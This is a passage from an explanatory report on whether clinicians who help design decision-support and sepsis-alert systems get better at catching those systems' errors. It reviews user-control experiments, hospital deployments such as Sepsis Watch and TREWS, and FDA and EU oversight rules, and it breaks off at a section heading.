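The highlighting also showed participants that the medical model used age, weight, body mass index, cholesterol and two blood pressure readings, but not smoking. They could therefore have discounted a reassuring prediction for a patient who smoked. The overall results suggest that they either did not reason this way or did not benefit from it, perhaps because the omitted information added little to the prediction. The result is poor evidence about doctors, who would know better how much smoking should matter.

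### Choosing algorithms and adjusting forecasts

Other researchers have studied algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even though it performs better than people do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) recruited participants through two online platforms. Some had process control, meaning they chose the model's inputs or its training algorithm. Others had outcome control, a say in how the model's predictions were used in the final decision.

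In Cheng and Chouldechova's experiments, participants were less averse to the model when they had chosen its training algorithm, but not when they had changed its inputs. Giving them both process and outcome control reduced aversion no more than either one alone. The experiments only partly reproduced earlier findings on outcome control, so the effects may depend on the task or the participants.

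Most people have some view on which facts should affect a prediction but little basis for preferring one training algorithm to another. If choosing an algorithm still made them more willing to use the model, the act of choosing may have mattered more than any knowledge they brought to it. That would weaken the idea that people accept a model more because they understand it. The study measured willingness to use a model, so it cannot show whether choosing inputs or algorithms helped people notice the model's errors.

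#### Small adjustments to a finished forecast

The earlier findings come from three experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018). Participants, who had a financial incentive to be accurate, chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built. In one task, described in Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, they predicted a student's percentile ranking. Participants had no say in the algorithm's label or inputs, but some could modify its forecasts.

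Participants chose the algorithm considerably more often if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. Being allowed to make even slight changes was enough, so they seem to have wanted some control without caring much how much they had. In an earlier manuscript, Dietvorst and colleagues also report that people who could modify the forecasts were more tolerant of errors and more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were.

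These results fit the ownership prediction better than the knowledge prediction, because adjusting a forecast by a few points teaches a person little about how the algorithm works. Greater tolerance of errors helps when people would otherwise abandon a good algorithm after one mistake. It would be less desirable in a doctor whose sepsis alert repeatedly missed the same kind of patient.

#### Vending machines and workers' own forecasts

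Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* describes a field experiment with a Japanese vending machine business in which an algorithm advised workers on which drinks to stock in each machine. The workers had an incentive to increase sales but were reluctant to follow the advice, mainly because it gave them more work, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). They were more willing to follow it once the algorithm incorporated their own sales forecasts.

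Ownership could explain the change, but workers might also have preferred the revised advice because it was closer to their own forecasts. Suppose a worker expects to sell 10 cans of a new tea and the algorithm predicts 30. If the revised algorithm averages the two figures, it predicts 20. She might follow this advice because it is closer to her own forecast, even if she doesn't know that her forecast influenced it. To separate the explanations, researchers could give other workers the same revised advice without telling them where it came from. Kawaguchi measured how much workers relied on the advice, not whether they could detect bad recommendations.

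Hospitals could face the same difficulty. If a team changes a model to match clinicians' views, clinicians will agree with it more often, including in cases where their views are wrong. The model could then correct fewer of their mistakes.

Users may be more helpful when choosing between models than when judging individual outputs. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), which reviews research on business forecasting, reports that people do not always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst ones. It also reports that people with control over which model is used can be more satisfied and make fewer adjustments to the forecasts afterwards. They may make fewer adjustments because they chose a better model or because they stopped checking its forecasts.

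### Why greater acceptance is not better judgement

The participants in Dietvorst's experiments did better because the algorithm forecast better than they did. A person can benefit in this way without becoming any better at recognising errors. When there are only two possible answers, and people become more willing to accept advice whether it is right or wrong, the effect on accuracy is:

change in accuracy = extra advice accepted × (share of advice that is right − share that is wrong)

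Both shares are calculated only from cases where the user and the system disagree. Suppose a design change leads people to accept the system's advice in 10 more of every 100 such cases, chosen without regard to whether the advice is right. The table shows the formula's results for the two tasks in Kornowicz and Thommes's experiment and for an invented system that is usually wrong when it disagrees with its users.

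| System | Right in disagreements | Extra corrections accepted | Extra errors accepted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 69.4% | 6.9 | 3.1 | +3.9 |
| Medical | 53.0% | 5.3 | 4.7 | +0.6 |
| Invented | 40% | 4 | 6 | −2 |

People's judgement is equally poor in all three rows. They accept more errors after the change in every row, but whether the change helps or harms them depends on the system. If a hospital saw its clinicians follow an alert more often after helping to design it, it would not know which row described its system.

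Greater acceptance can still be useful, and it would probably have helped the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, who rejected most of the AI's corrections. But it would have helped by reducing underreliance, which is not evidence that participation improves judgement.

### Correcting a model's mistakes

Users can also influence a model by correcting its outputs, since developers can train the model on those corrections. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 online workers to review 90 photographs in three rounds. A system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. Some participants only judged whether each result was right. Others also fixed the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds.

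The researchers had in fact prepared all the boxes in advance. Every participant saw 18 errors in total, but over the three rounds the error rate fell for some, rose for others, and stayed constant for the rest. The researchers expected people to trust the system more if it appeared to improve after their corrections.

Instead, participants who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than the others, whether or not the system improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors made them easier to remember, because fixing a box takes more effort than confirming it is right. This result goes against the ownership prediction, but it does not support the knowledge prediction either, because both groups had seen the same number of errors and the lower estimates therefore did not come from better evidence about the system.

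A follow-up by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated the act of correcting the system from the belief that it was learning. In the first experiment, 107 participants did the same face task, with some of the data carried over from 2020. Telling people that the system was learning had no significant effect. According to the abstract, making corrections lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was significant in this experiment. Participants who fixed boxes did rate the system's change over time more negatively, although its accuracy had not changed.

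#### Feedback on a matter of opinion

In two further experiments, 238 participants reviewed software that classified textbook passages as history or computer science. Some of them could also edit the list of five words that had most influenced each classification, which is closer to choosing a model's inputs than moving a box is. Being able to edit the list had no significant effect on trust or on estimates of accuracy. Participants in every group thought the software became more accurate over time, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

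Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feedback. People who fix a box are correcting an obvious factual mistake about whether a photograph contains a face, while people who edit the list are adjusting the software to match their own view of which words matter most in a passage, which is partly a matter of opinion. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers did not compare the two kinds of feedback within one experiment. If their explanation is right, choosing a label for sepsis is probably more like editing the words than fixing the boxes, because experienced doctors disagree about who has sepsis.

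The same paper describes an earlier study of software that recommends academic papers to cite. Users who could adjust how it weighted its recommendations rated the same recommendations as more relevant, and tended to accept recommendations right after making an adjustment. This is some of the clearest evidence here for the ownership prediction, because the recommendations were no better. But relevance is partly a matter of opinion, and a poor citation does less harm than a missed infection.

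The text classifier had the kind of flaw the knowledge prediction is about. The researchers had altered it to treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as evidence that a passage was about history. A participant who kept removing "hardware" from the lists might have learned to doubt the classifier whenever that word appeared. The researchers could have tested this by asking participants to predict its errors on new passages, but they mainly measured trust and perceived accuracy and relevance. They also recorded whether participants recognised wrong classifications, but used this only to exclude people who did badly, not to compare the groups.

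### Pathologists who adjusted what counts as similar

The closest clinical test is of SMILY, a search tool that Cai, Reif and colleagues built at Google and described in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019). A pathologist gives SMILY an image of a tissue sample, and it returns similar images from past patients with their diagnoses. The pathologist can then change the variables that determine which past images count as similar.

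SMILY compares images as lists of numbers, like the software described earlier that shows similar past cases. If the pathologist crops the image to a single gland, the software searches for that gland alone. If she marks some of the results as relevant, it averages their numbers and searches near the average. She can also move a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands, which help to distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer. To create the sliders, pathologists labelled images that contained each feature, and the software learned how the numbers change as the feature becomes more prominent:

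new search point = original image + slider setting × direction of the feature

Twelve pathologists diagnosed six prostate images that colleagues had previously disagreed about. They used SMILY for three of the images and an ordinary list of similar images for the other three, then rated both tools on several seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Ordinary list | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
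| Trust in the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust in its benevolence | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Willingness to continue using it | 2.7 | 5.6 |

Trust rose sharply, but diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly. With only 36 diagnoses for each version, the study could not have detected a small difference, and Cai and colleagues say that detecting one would require a full clinical trial. The increase in trust fits the ownership prediction. It may also have been justified, because pathologists found more useful images when they could adjust the search.

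#### Using the controls to question the algorithm

The pathologists also used the tools in a way that fits the knowledge prediction. When SMILY returned an unexpected diagnosis, some wondered whether it was wrong or had detected something they had missed. They guessed which feature had caused the result, cropped it out and searched again. Over time, some began cropping images before they searched, to remove areas they knew would skew the results.

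This is more active than reading a heat map, because the pathologist tests a prediction about the algorithm. If the unexpected diagnosis disappears when she removes a gland, she learns that the search was responding to that gland, but she must still judge whether the gland is medically important. Cai and colleagues observed this behaviour and interviewed the pathologists about it, but did not measure how often the pathologists correctly identified a misleading result. To do so, the researchers could have given them searches that overemphasised an irrelevant feature and counted how many they rejected with and without the tools.

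The pathologists changed the comparison for one patient at a time and could see the effect within seconds. Clinicians who help build a hospital's system usually set its criteria once, for thousands of patients, and may wait months for the result, so they would have less chance to learn how each choice affects the output.

Immediate control creates a risk that pathologists will steer the search towards what they already believe. If a pathologist suspects grade 4 cancer and moves the slider towards fused glands, the search will tend to return more grade 4 cases, because fused glands are typical of that grade. If she then takes these cases as support for her diagnosis, she is counting her own suspicion twice. Some pathologists said they felt reassured when a refined search returned more images with the diagnosis they had in mind, although one worried about putting too much personal interpretation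 into the search.

Cai and colleagues found no sign that this made diagnoses worse, but they warn of confirmation bias. They suggest the software could point out refinements the pathologist has not tried, or alert her when a change strengthens the evidence for a diagnosis she was not considering.

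## Systems whose criteria clinicians helped to set

Some hospitals use systems that their own clinicians helped to build. Studies of these systems describe which design decisions the clinicians took part in and how their colleagues used the finished system. They are mostly about trust and use, and none of those described here compared how many errors the clinicians who helped with the design caught with how many other users caught.

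### How often clinicians take part, and in what

Schwartz, Moy and colleagues (2021), in *Clinician involvement in research on machine learning-based predictive clinical decision support*, reviewed 80 studies of hospital systems that make predictions from electronic health records. Of these studies, 95% covered developing and evaluating a model, but only 28% of those described involving clinical experts. Clinicians took part most often at the start, when teams decided what a system should do, and at the end, when hospitals evaluated it in use. They less often helped select inputs, prepare data or supply the correct answers for a model to learn from, although these steps determine much of a system's criteria.

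The true rate of involvement may be higher than 28%. In the letter *Looking for clinician involvement under the wrong lamp post* (2021), Sendak, Gao and colleagues objected that the review had defined involvement too narrowly and overlooked clinicians who co-authored the studies. In their reply, *Response to* (2021), Schwartz, Moy and colleagues accepted that they should have called involvement "not widely reported" instead of not widely practised. But they added that a co-author who works only in research or management can't offer the same expertise as someone who still treats patients and will use the system.

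Published guidance does little to fill the gap. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating or reporting on such systems. Nine made no recommendations about clinicians, and most of the others treated them as users to satisfy rather than experts to consult. The table shows how many frameworks addressed each kind of task and what a clinician might learn from it.

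| Task | What a clinician might learn from it | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem, which can include the label | Which patients the label misses or wrongly includes | 4 |
| Preparing data, including lists of codes | How recording habits distort the data | 0 |
| Choosing inputs | What the model can and cannot take into account | 2 |
| Labelling cases or setting the correct answers | Where experts disagree | 2 |
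| Testing whether the system is usable and acceptable | When and how the output appears | 6 |

The frameworks paid most attention to interface testing, the task that teaches clinicians least about why an output might be wrong. A nurse who spends a week testing the colours and buttons of a sepsis alert may never learn that the model predicts a billing code. Labelling cases can also teach less than expected, because a consultant who labels 50 records may not know how the developers will combine her labels with her colleagues'.

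A clinician may approve a finished product without learning anything about its criteria. Evans and colleagues note that NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the UK's health service, asks developers in its guidance to show either that relevant professionals were involved in design, development or testing, or simply that they support deployment. A company could therefore truthfully cite the support of clinicians who had no say in the label, codes or threshold.

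Evans and colleagues single out data preparation as a missed opportunity to involve clinicians. Clinicians know how diagnoses and treatments are recorded, so they could advise on which codes identify a disease. In the hypothetical hospital where billing staff missed sepsis when doctors wrote "pneumonia with kidney failure", a ward doctor might have predicted the problem before anyone trained a model.

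### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital's sepsis system, Sepsis Watch, is one of the best-documented cases of clinicians helping to set a model's criteria. Members of its development team and an independently funded anthropologist describe the project in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020).

Front-line physicians proposed the project in 2016 and wanted to avoid repeating the problems of an earlier warning system at Duke. That system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients. Staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications, and patients' outcomes had not improved.

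#### What the clinicians decided

The team at Duke believed that most failures in sepsis care there happened after someone had recognised the disease, because hospital staff then have to complete dozens of steps within six hours. It therefore designed most of the software to track whether patients received each part of their treatment. The team defined its goal by SEP-1, the federal quality measure, which had the advantage that the hospital already had to report on it.

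The clinicians then limited the pilot to patients in the emergency department, because local records showed that more than 40% of sepsis cases emerged there. They also helped select the patients whose records would train the model. Clinical experts specified and reviewed every data element the model used, and clinicians helped design its evaluation.

The team set the alert threshold at a risk score of 60% after several rounds of chart review. Patients above that score appear in red on a tablet computer. Only about 20% of alerts at that threshold were correct. Someone who read the score as a 60% chance of sepsis would have expected three times as many true cases, but a clinician who had taken part in the chart reviews would have known not to read it that way.

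Because of the earlier trouble with pop-ups, the clinicians also decided that the system would not alert doctors directly. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the tablet and phones the emergency physician about each patient who has a high risk score or already meets the sepsis criteria, which the software checks separately. The physician decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis, and the nurse records the decision.

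The team did not set out to explain the model's individual predictions. Experts disagree about what sepsis is, and Sendak and colleagues argue that doctors routinely use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work. The team tried to earn trust by testing the model on local patients, presenting its successes and failures at staff meetings, and registering the clinical trial in advance.

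#### The Model Facts sheet

Front-line clinicians helped the team design a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based partly on medicine labels. According to the sheet, the model estimates a patient's probability of meeting sepsis criteria within the next four hours. The sheet also listed an AUROC of 0.88 on patients from 2014 and 2015 and 0.94 on emergency patients from 2018, and noted that results from prospective use were not yet available.

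The warnings were more useful for challenging an output. The team had not trained or tested the model on patients in intensive care, and had trained it to find only the first episode of sepsis in a hospital stay. A doctor who had read this would have a specific reason to ignore a reassuring score for a patient who had recovered from one infection and then developed a fever in her third week in hospital. The sheet also included an instruction for hospitals to stop using the model if staff raised concerns or its performance got worse.

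Sendak and colleagues do not report whether nurses or physicians read the sheet, remembered it or caught more errors because of it. Evans and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how users will respond to such labels. A simple test would be to give the sheet to half of a group of clinicians and show all of them the same patients, including some in the situations the sheet warns about.

#### What happened in use

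The anthropologist's work included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The researchers found that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot but adjusted over time. Clinicians' participation in the design therefore may not have prevented some initial overreliance among the staff as a whole. The researchers did not separate staff who had helped build the system from those who had not, so the designers may have been more sceptical from the start.

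The nurses also added a safeguard that the design team had not planned. Before calling a physician, they began opening the patient's full record, which gave them a chance to notice when a high score made no sense. They did this partly because they had to justify the call and answer the physician's questions. This resembles the earlier finding that pilots who felt accountable were more likely to double-check automation, though Sendak and colleagues did not count how many wrong alerts the nurses caught this way.

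Reading the record before each call protects against commission errors but not omission errors. If a patient with early sepsis has a low score and does not yet meet the sepsis criteria, nothing on the tablet prompts the nurse to call, and the physician hears nothing.

### TREWS and users who misunderstood the model

Experience with another sepsis system suggests that clinicians can readily use a model without understanding it. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at a 285-bed community hospital in the United States. TREWS calculates risk from patterns in a patient's history and current measurements, whereas the hospital's previous alert applied fixed rules.

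All the clinicians preferred TREWS to the old alert, but most could not say how its logic differed. Many thought it was better simply because it considered more measurements, and some wrongly believed that it checked whether each value had crossed a set limit. A doctor who believed this might look for the one abnormal value that triggered the alert and dismiss the alert if she found none, even though the model could have responded to a combination of mildly abnormal values.

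The clinicians did not see this as an obstacle. They said an alert could make them consider another diagnosis, but that they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with the alert. They regarded themselves as responsible for the decision. At five hospitals over two years, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and 38% of the evaluated alerts were confirmed cases of sepsis.

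These interviews are better evidence of how clinicians saw their role than of how they made decisions. In the intensive care simulation described earlier, physicians who would have rejected an unsafe dose still moved their own prescriptions towards it. A clinician who sincerely reports that an alert did not sway her could therefore be wrong. Some interviewees worried about this in their colleagues, and one had seen people stop assessing patients once a tool told them what to do.

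#### A change that clinicians asked for

After feedback from the hospital's clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so that a doctor could verify the problem at the bedside. Henry and colleagues think this probably helped clinicians trust and accept the alerts.

The change made commission errors easier to avoid, because a doctor could compare each alert with something visible in the patient. But it also made the absence of an alert easier to misread. If the model calculates a high risk for a patient whose organs are still working normally, the software holds back the alert, and a doctor who doesn't know about the delay may assume the patient is safe. Those who asked for the change would know not to assume this, but everyone who joined the hospital later would have to be told.

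Some users did want to know about such choices and valued being able to ask about the design during training sessions. One said that when she used the tool, "I'm applying the judgment of the creators of that tool." Another wanted to know which patients the developers had used and whether those patients resembled her own. These are questions about labels and comparison groups, and clinicians can ask them without knowing any machine learning.

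### Rewriting alerts at Vanderbilt

Clinicians can revise hand-written rules more easily because they can read them. Vanderbilt University Medical Center invited its staff to do this in a programme called Clickbusters. According to VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022), volunteers examined existing alerts and proposed changes to when they appeared and who saw them. They recommended removing some alerts and found that others could not be improved. The programme's sponsors or a clinical committee then decided on each proposal.

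*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that after the volunteers reviewed 84 alerts in two rounds, the hospital's software produced over 70,000 fewer alerts a week, a reduction of about 15%.

Fewer alerts should mean less fatigue, but a reduction of this size only slightly raises the share of alerts that are important. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are important and the volunteers remove 15 unimportant ones. The share of important alerts rises from 10% to just under 12%, so a doctor who had learned to dismiss most alerts would still have good reason to do so. If one of the 15 had been important, patients would have lost some protection, but the reduction in alerts would have been the same. Volunteers earned points and prizes for their overall impact on the system, which could tempt them to remove too many alerts, so it mattered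 that someone else made the final decision.

The volunteers must have learned a great deal about the alerts they examined, including which patients the rules made no sense for. Researchers could have used the programme to test the knowledge prediction by comparing how volunteers and their colleagues later responded to the same alerts, with experts judging which overrides were appropriate.

### Radiologists who questioned the labels

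Clinicians can also examine a system's criteria when deciding whether to buy it. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed managers at a large US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. Qualified experts had supplied the labels for all five, and each tool had scored well against its labels. None met the hospital's expectations when staff tried it in practice.

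The managers looked for a reason and began to question the labels. A label records an expert's conclusion, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", and makes it look more certain than it was. It leaves out how experts deal with their uncertainty. A radiologist might compare a scan with an earlier one, read the patient's history or ask a colleague. Once the managers understood this, they had a better idea of what each tool could and could not do.

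This is some of the most direct field evidence that examining a label helps people interpret a system. However, the managers traced the tools' failures to the labels only after seeing disappointing results, and they had the time and authority to investigate. A doctor who sees one output for one patient can't see a pattern of failures and doesn't have time to look for one.

In a second study, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), the same three researchers followed radiologists in three departments that used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without an explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

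Only the radiologists who assessed lung cancer consistently took the AI's results into account. They routinely worked out how the AI's finding related to their own, for example by going back to the image to see what could have prompted it. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and generally left the AI's results out of their final decisions. They could avoid commission errors that way, but they also missed any corrections the AI could have provided.

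The radiologists who questioned their tool well did not need to design it. They differed from the others in how they worked with its output, which depends partly on how much time radiologists have and how easily they can check a finding. The researchers studied how the departments worked and did not score each reading against a known answer, so the lung radiologists may have been better at using the AI without being better at detecting its mistakes.

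### Trials run by a system's own developers

*Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance and Patient Outcomes* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) provides broader evidence on a slightly different question. It reviewed 100 controlled trials and found that decision support improved clinicians' performance in 74% of the trials whose authors had also developed the system, and in 28% of the others.

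Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in *Features of Effective Computerised Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which covered 162 randomised trials. The odds of success were about four times as high when developers evaluated their own system. For example, if 40% of independent trials succeeded, about 73% of the developers' trials would succeed.

One explanation for this is that a system fits a hospital better when the people who build it work there and know its patients, records and routines, as the Duke team did. Another is that developers are committed to their system and, when they are on site, can train staff, answer complaints and repair faults within days. The Duke team kept a large monitor in its office that showed what the model was doing, and released a new version of the interface two months into the pilot. Independent evaluators usually assess a system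 as supplied, without adapting it.

The last explanation is bias. Developers choose which outcomes to measure and when, and they may be slower to publish a failure. They can bias the results without meaning to, for example by picking the outcome they designed the system to improve. The Duke team guarded against this by naming its outcomes before the trial and appointing an outside board to monitor safety. The team also discussed turning the system off if it did not meet their targets.

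Researchers could partly separate these explanations by testing the same system in other hospitals and changing who evaluates it. If fit is responsible, the system should do well in its original hospital even when outsiders run the trial, and worse elsewhere. If commitment is responsible, the benefit should fade when the developers leave. If biased evaluation is responsible, the benefit should shrink when independent researchers assess the same patients using outcomes agreed on in advance.

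Developers can run a trial of their own system without having consulted clinicians about its criteria. Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Clinical Practice Using Clinical Decision Support Systems*, looked for features that predicted success in 70 trials and found four that did so independently. These were giving advice automatically as part of normal work, giving it when and where clinicians made the decision, recommending an action, and using a computer to produce the advice. User participation in development was not among the four, though it could still help indirectly, since clinicians are well placed to say when and where they need advice.

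Clinicians may not use a tool even when members of their own profession helped develop it. A research group in Queensland that included pharmacists developed and tested a tool to help hospital pharmacists find patients at high risk of harm from their medication. Lam, Barras and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction* that the tool's effect was limited because pharmacists did not use it enough. The group then interviewed 22 doctors, pharmacists and informatics staff, who wanted, among other things, to be able to override a score and send feedback about it.

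In all of these reviews, a trial counted as a success if clinicians' performance or patients' health improved. A system can produce either improvement by being right often and easy to follow, so the reviews contain almost no evidence about whether anyone became better at noticing when it was wrong.

### From the few who design to the many who use

A hospital can put only a few clinicians on a design team, so nearly all of the possible benefit to patients depends on what the other clinicians learn. Suppose 400 doctors and nurses use a sepsis alert and accept 50% of its wrong advice. If helping to choose the alert's criteria lowered that rate to 25% for six of them, the average across all 400 would fall only to 49.6%. If those six could also pass on enough of what they know to lower their colleagues' rate by 5 percentage points, the average would fall to about 44.7%.

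At Duke, this knowledge had to pass through several people. The first four users of Sepsis Watch were clinical experts who had helped design it. They used it for three months before launch, while it ran without affecting patients, which helped them train others. Two rapid response nurses had also taken part in the design, and their colleagues learned about the system in one-to-one training sessions. The emergency physicians, who made the final decision about each patient, heard about it at staff meetings but never saw the interface, and many were unaware of the system in the first few weeks.

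The last person in such a chain is likely to receive the instruction, such as "call about every patient in red", without the reasons behind it. A clinician needs those reasons when a case doesn't fit. A physician could correctly treat every call as a prompt to examine the patient and still not know that only one in five of the high-risk alerts was right.

#### Trust can travel without the knowledge

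Clinicians may pass on their confidence in a system to colleagues more easily than their understanding of it. Many TREWS users told Henry and colleagues that they used it because a colleague or head of department had endorsed it. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians about CONCERN, a system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Clinician involvement was one of five themes related to how accurate clinicians thought such systems were. For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (2026), Barry, Purdue and colleagues interviewed intensive care staff, who also saw designing a system together as a way to build trust, though they had no working system to judge.

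It is reasonable to trust a system more because clinicians helped set its criteria, if their involvement improved those criteria. But a doctor who is told only that colleagues helped build the system doesn't learn where it fails, and she may check it less. The prediction that a sense of ownership reduces checking would then also apply to people who had no part in the design.

CONCERN bases its predictions largely on nurses' behaviour, including what they write in their notes and how often they measure a patient's vital signs, because both change when nurses are worried. One nurse told Schwartz and colleagues that she could cite a red score as evidence that a patient needed intervention. But the score may have turned red because she was worried and had checked the patient more often. As with the antibiotic orders in Epic's original model, a doctor who didn't know this could mistake the score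 for independent confirmation of her concern.

A clinician using CONCERN can click on the coloured circle to see the five kinds of input behind the prediction and how much each contributed. Yet clinicians may not have time to look at this. TREWS users had little opportunity to explore such features while treating patients, and learned about the system mostly from training, colleagues and watching how it behaved with different patients.

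#### What a design team could hand over

A hospital could therefore try to teach the criteria before clinicians need them. The design team could write down the label in one sentence, then list the patients it is most likely to get wrong and the alternatives the team rejected. New staff could then work through a few real cases that show each weakness. For TREWS, one case could be a patient who had a high risk score but no alert because her organs had not yet begun to fail.

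The monthly meetings at Duke suggest another way to pass on the designers' knowledge. A committee that included emergency physicians and nurses discussed individual cases in which the diagnosis or treatment of sepsis had failed, and passed what it learned to the emergency physicians. If the people at such meetings also discussed whether the label, an input or the threshold had contributed to the failure, those who joined after the launch could gradually learn what the designers knew. This would also help the designers, who may have forgotten their reasons or never seen how the system fails at night.

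The software could display some of this information itself, for example by showing "no alert: waiting for signs of organ dysfunction" instead of nothing. That would reach every user when they need it, including temporary staff who had missed the training. It would also give clinicians more to read, so the design team would have to choose the one or two facts most likely to change a decision.

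## What regulators and courts expect of the clinician

Regulators in the United States and the European Union assume that clinicians can review a system's output and reject it when it is wrong. Under their rules, clinicians get some of the information they need to do this, but the rules do not specifically require developers to tell them which label or codes a system uses. The table summarises the three main sets of rules.

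| Rule | What clinicians should be able to do | Information they should have | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device regulation | Review the basis for a recommendation and rely mainly on their own judgement | Intended use, inputs, development and testing, missing data | In force, but the list of information is only a recommendation |
| US certification of health software | Look up details of a tool | Output, intended use, training and test data | Removed from 28 December 2026 |
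| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override outputs | Instructions for use | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |

### The US test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the guidance on which software is excluded. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a revision of 6 January 2026 replaced the 2022 guidance. FDA (2026) issued a corrected version on 29 January.

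Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's laboratory results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
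4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion rules out software that analyzes X-rays, mammograms or pathology slides. A drug interaction warning usually meets the first three, so its status depends on the fourth.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer can meet it by clearly explaining how the software works, even if few clinicians read the explanation. FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it does not ask them to show that clinicians catch wrong recommendations. The experiments described earlier make it doubtful that explanations help clinicians do this.

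The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of any clinical studies. The output should show when a patient's data has missing or unexpected values.

FDA's disclosure requirements can be demanding. In one of its examples, software reads a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and doctors have time to review its recommendations. FDA would still regulate it as a device, because the developers have not adequately disclosed which information it takes from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

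These disclosures cover input variables well and other criteria less well. Suppose a tool estimates a patient's risk of developing heart failure within five years, and its label is a billing code. The developers could list the inputs, describe the hospitals that supplied the data and report high accuracy without mentioning the code. FDA asks for enough information for a clinician to understand the basis of a recommendation. That should arguably include the label, but FDA's list does not name the label, the codes or the alert threshold. Comparison variables appear in an example about chronic lung disease, in which the software compares a patient's daily steps with those of people of similar age, disease severity and demographics.

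### Automation bias and urgent decisions

FDA discusses both commission and omission errors in its guidance. It states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users do not have time to consider other information. It therefore considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion. Software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is a device, so FDA would regulate the sepsis alert for the woman on the surgical ward.

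The experimental evidence is less clear than FDA's statement suggests. In the pathology experiment, participants moved further towards the AI's estimates under a ten-second countdown, but they did not make more harmful switches. FDA's policy does not depend entirely on that evidence, because a doctor with 30 seconds to act cannot review how a developer validated an algorithm, even if she is not inclined to defer to it.

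It is hard to tell which decisions FDA considers time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA moved its limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth without defining the term. FDA's examples help somewhat. FDA would regulate a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, but does not intend to enforce device requirements for one that estimates future risk from information such as smoking and blood pressure. Yet it counts as time-critical software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily measurements, although a doctor might have several days to respond.

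Developers normally have to offer a range of options to meet the third criterion, but the 2026 guidance also says FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a single option if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This spares clinicians from reading implausible alternatives. But if the software wrongly treats an option as the only appropriate one, it will not show the clinician any others. In the Wuhan experiment, seeing the AI's top two choices with their probabilities partly protected medical students from its errors, at least when it gave no explanation.

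The independent-review test is also much better suited to commission errors than to omission errors. A doctor can review the basis for a recommendation to start antibiotics, but if no recommendation appears, she has nothing to review. To protect her from omission errors, developers would have to tell her beforehand which patients the system is likely to miss. The FDA recommends that developers describe untested groups of patients, which would help if she remembered the description when one of those patients arrived.

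### US disclosure rules and their removal

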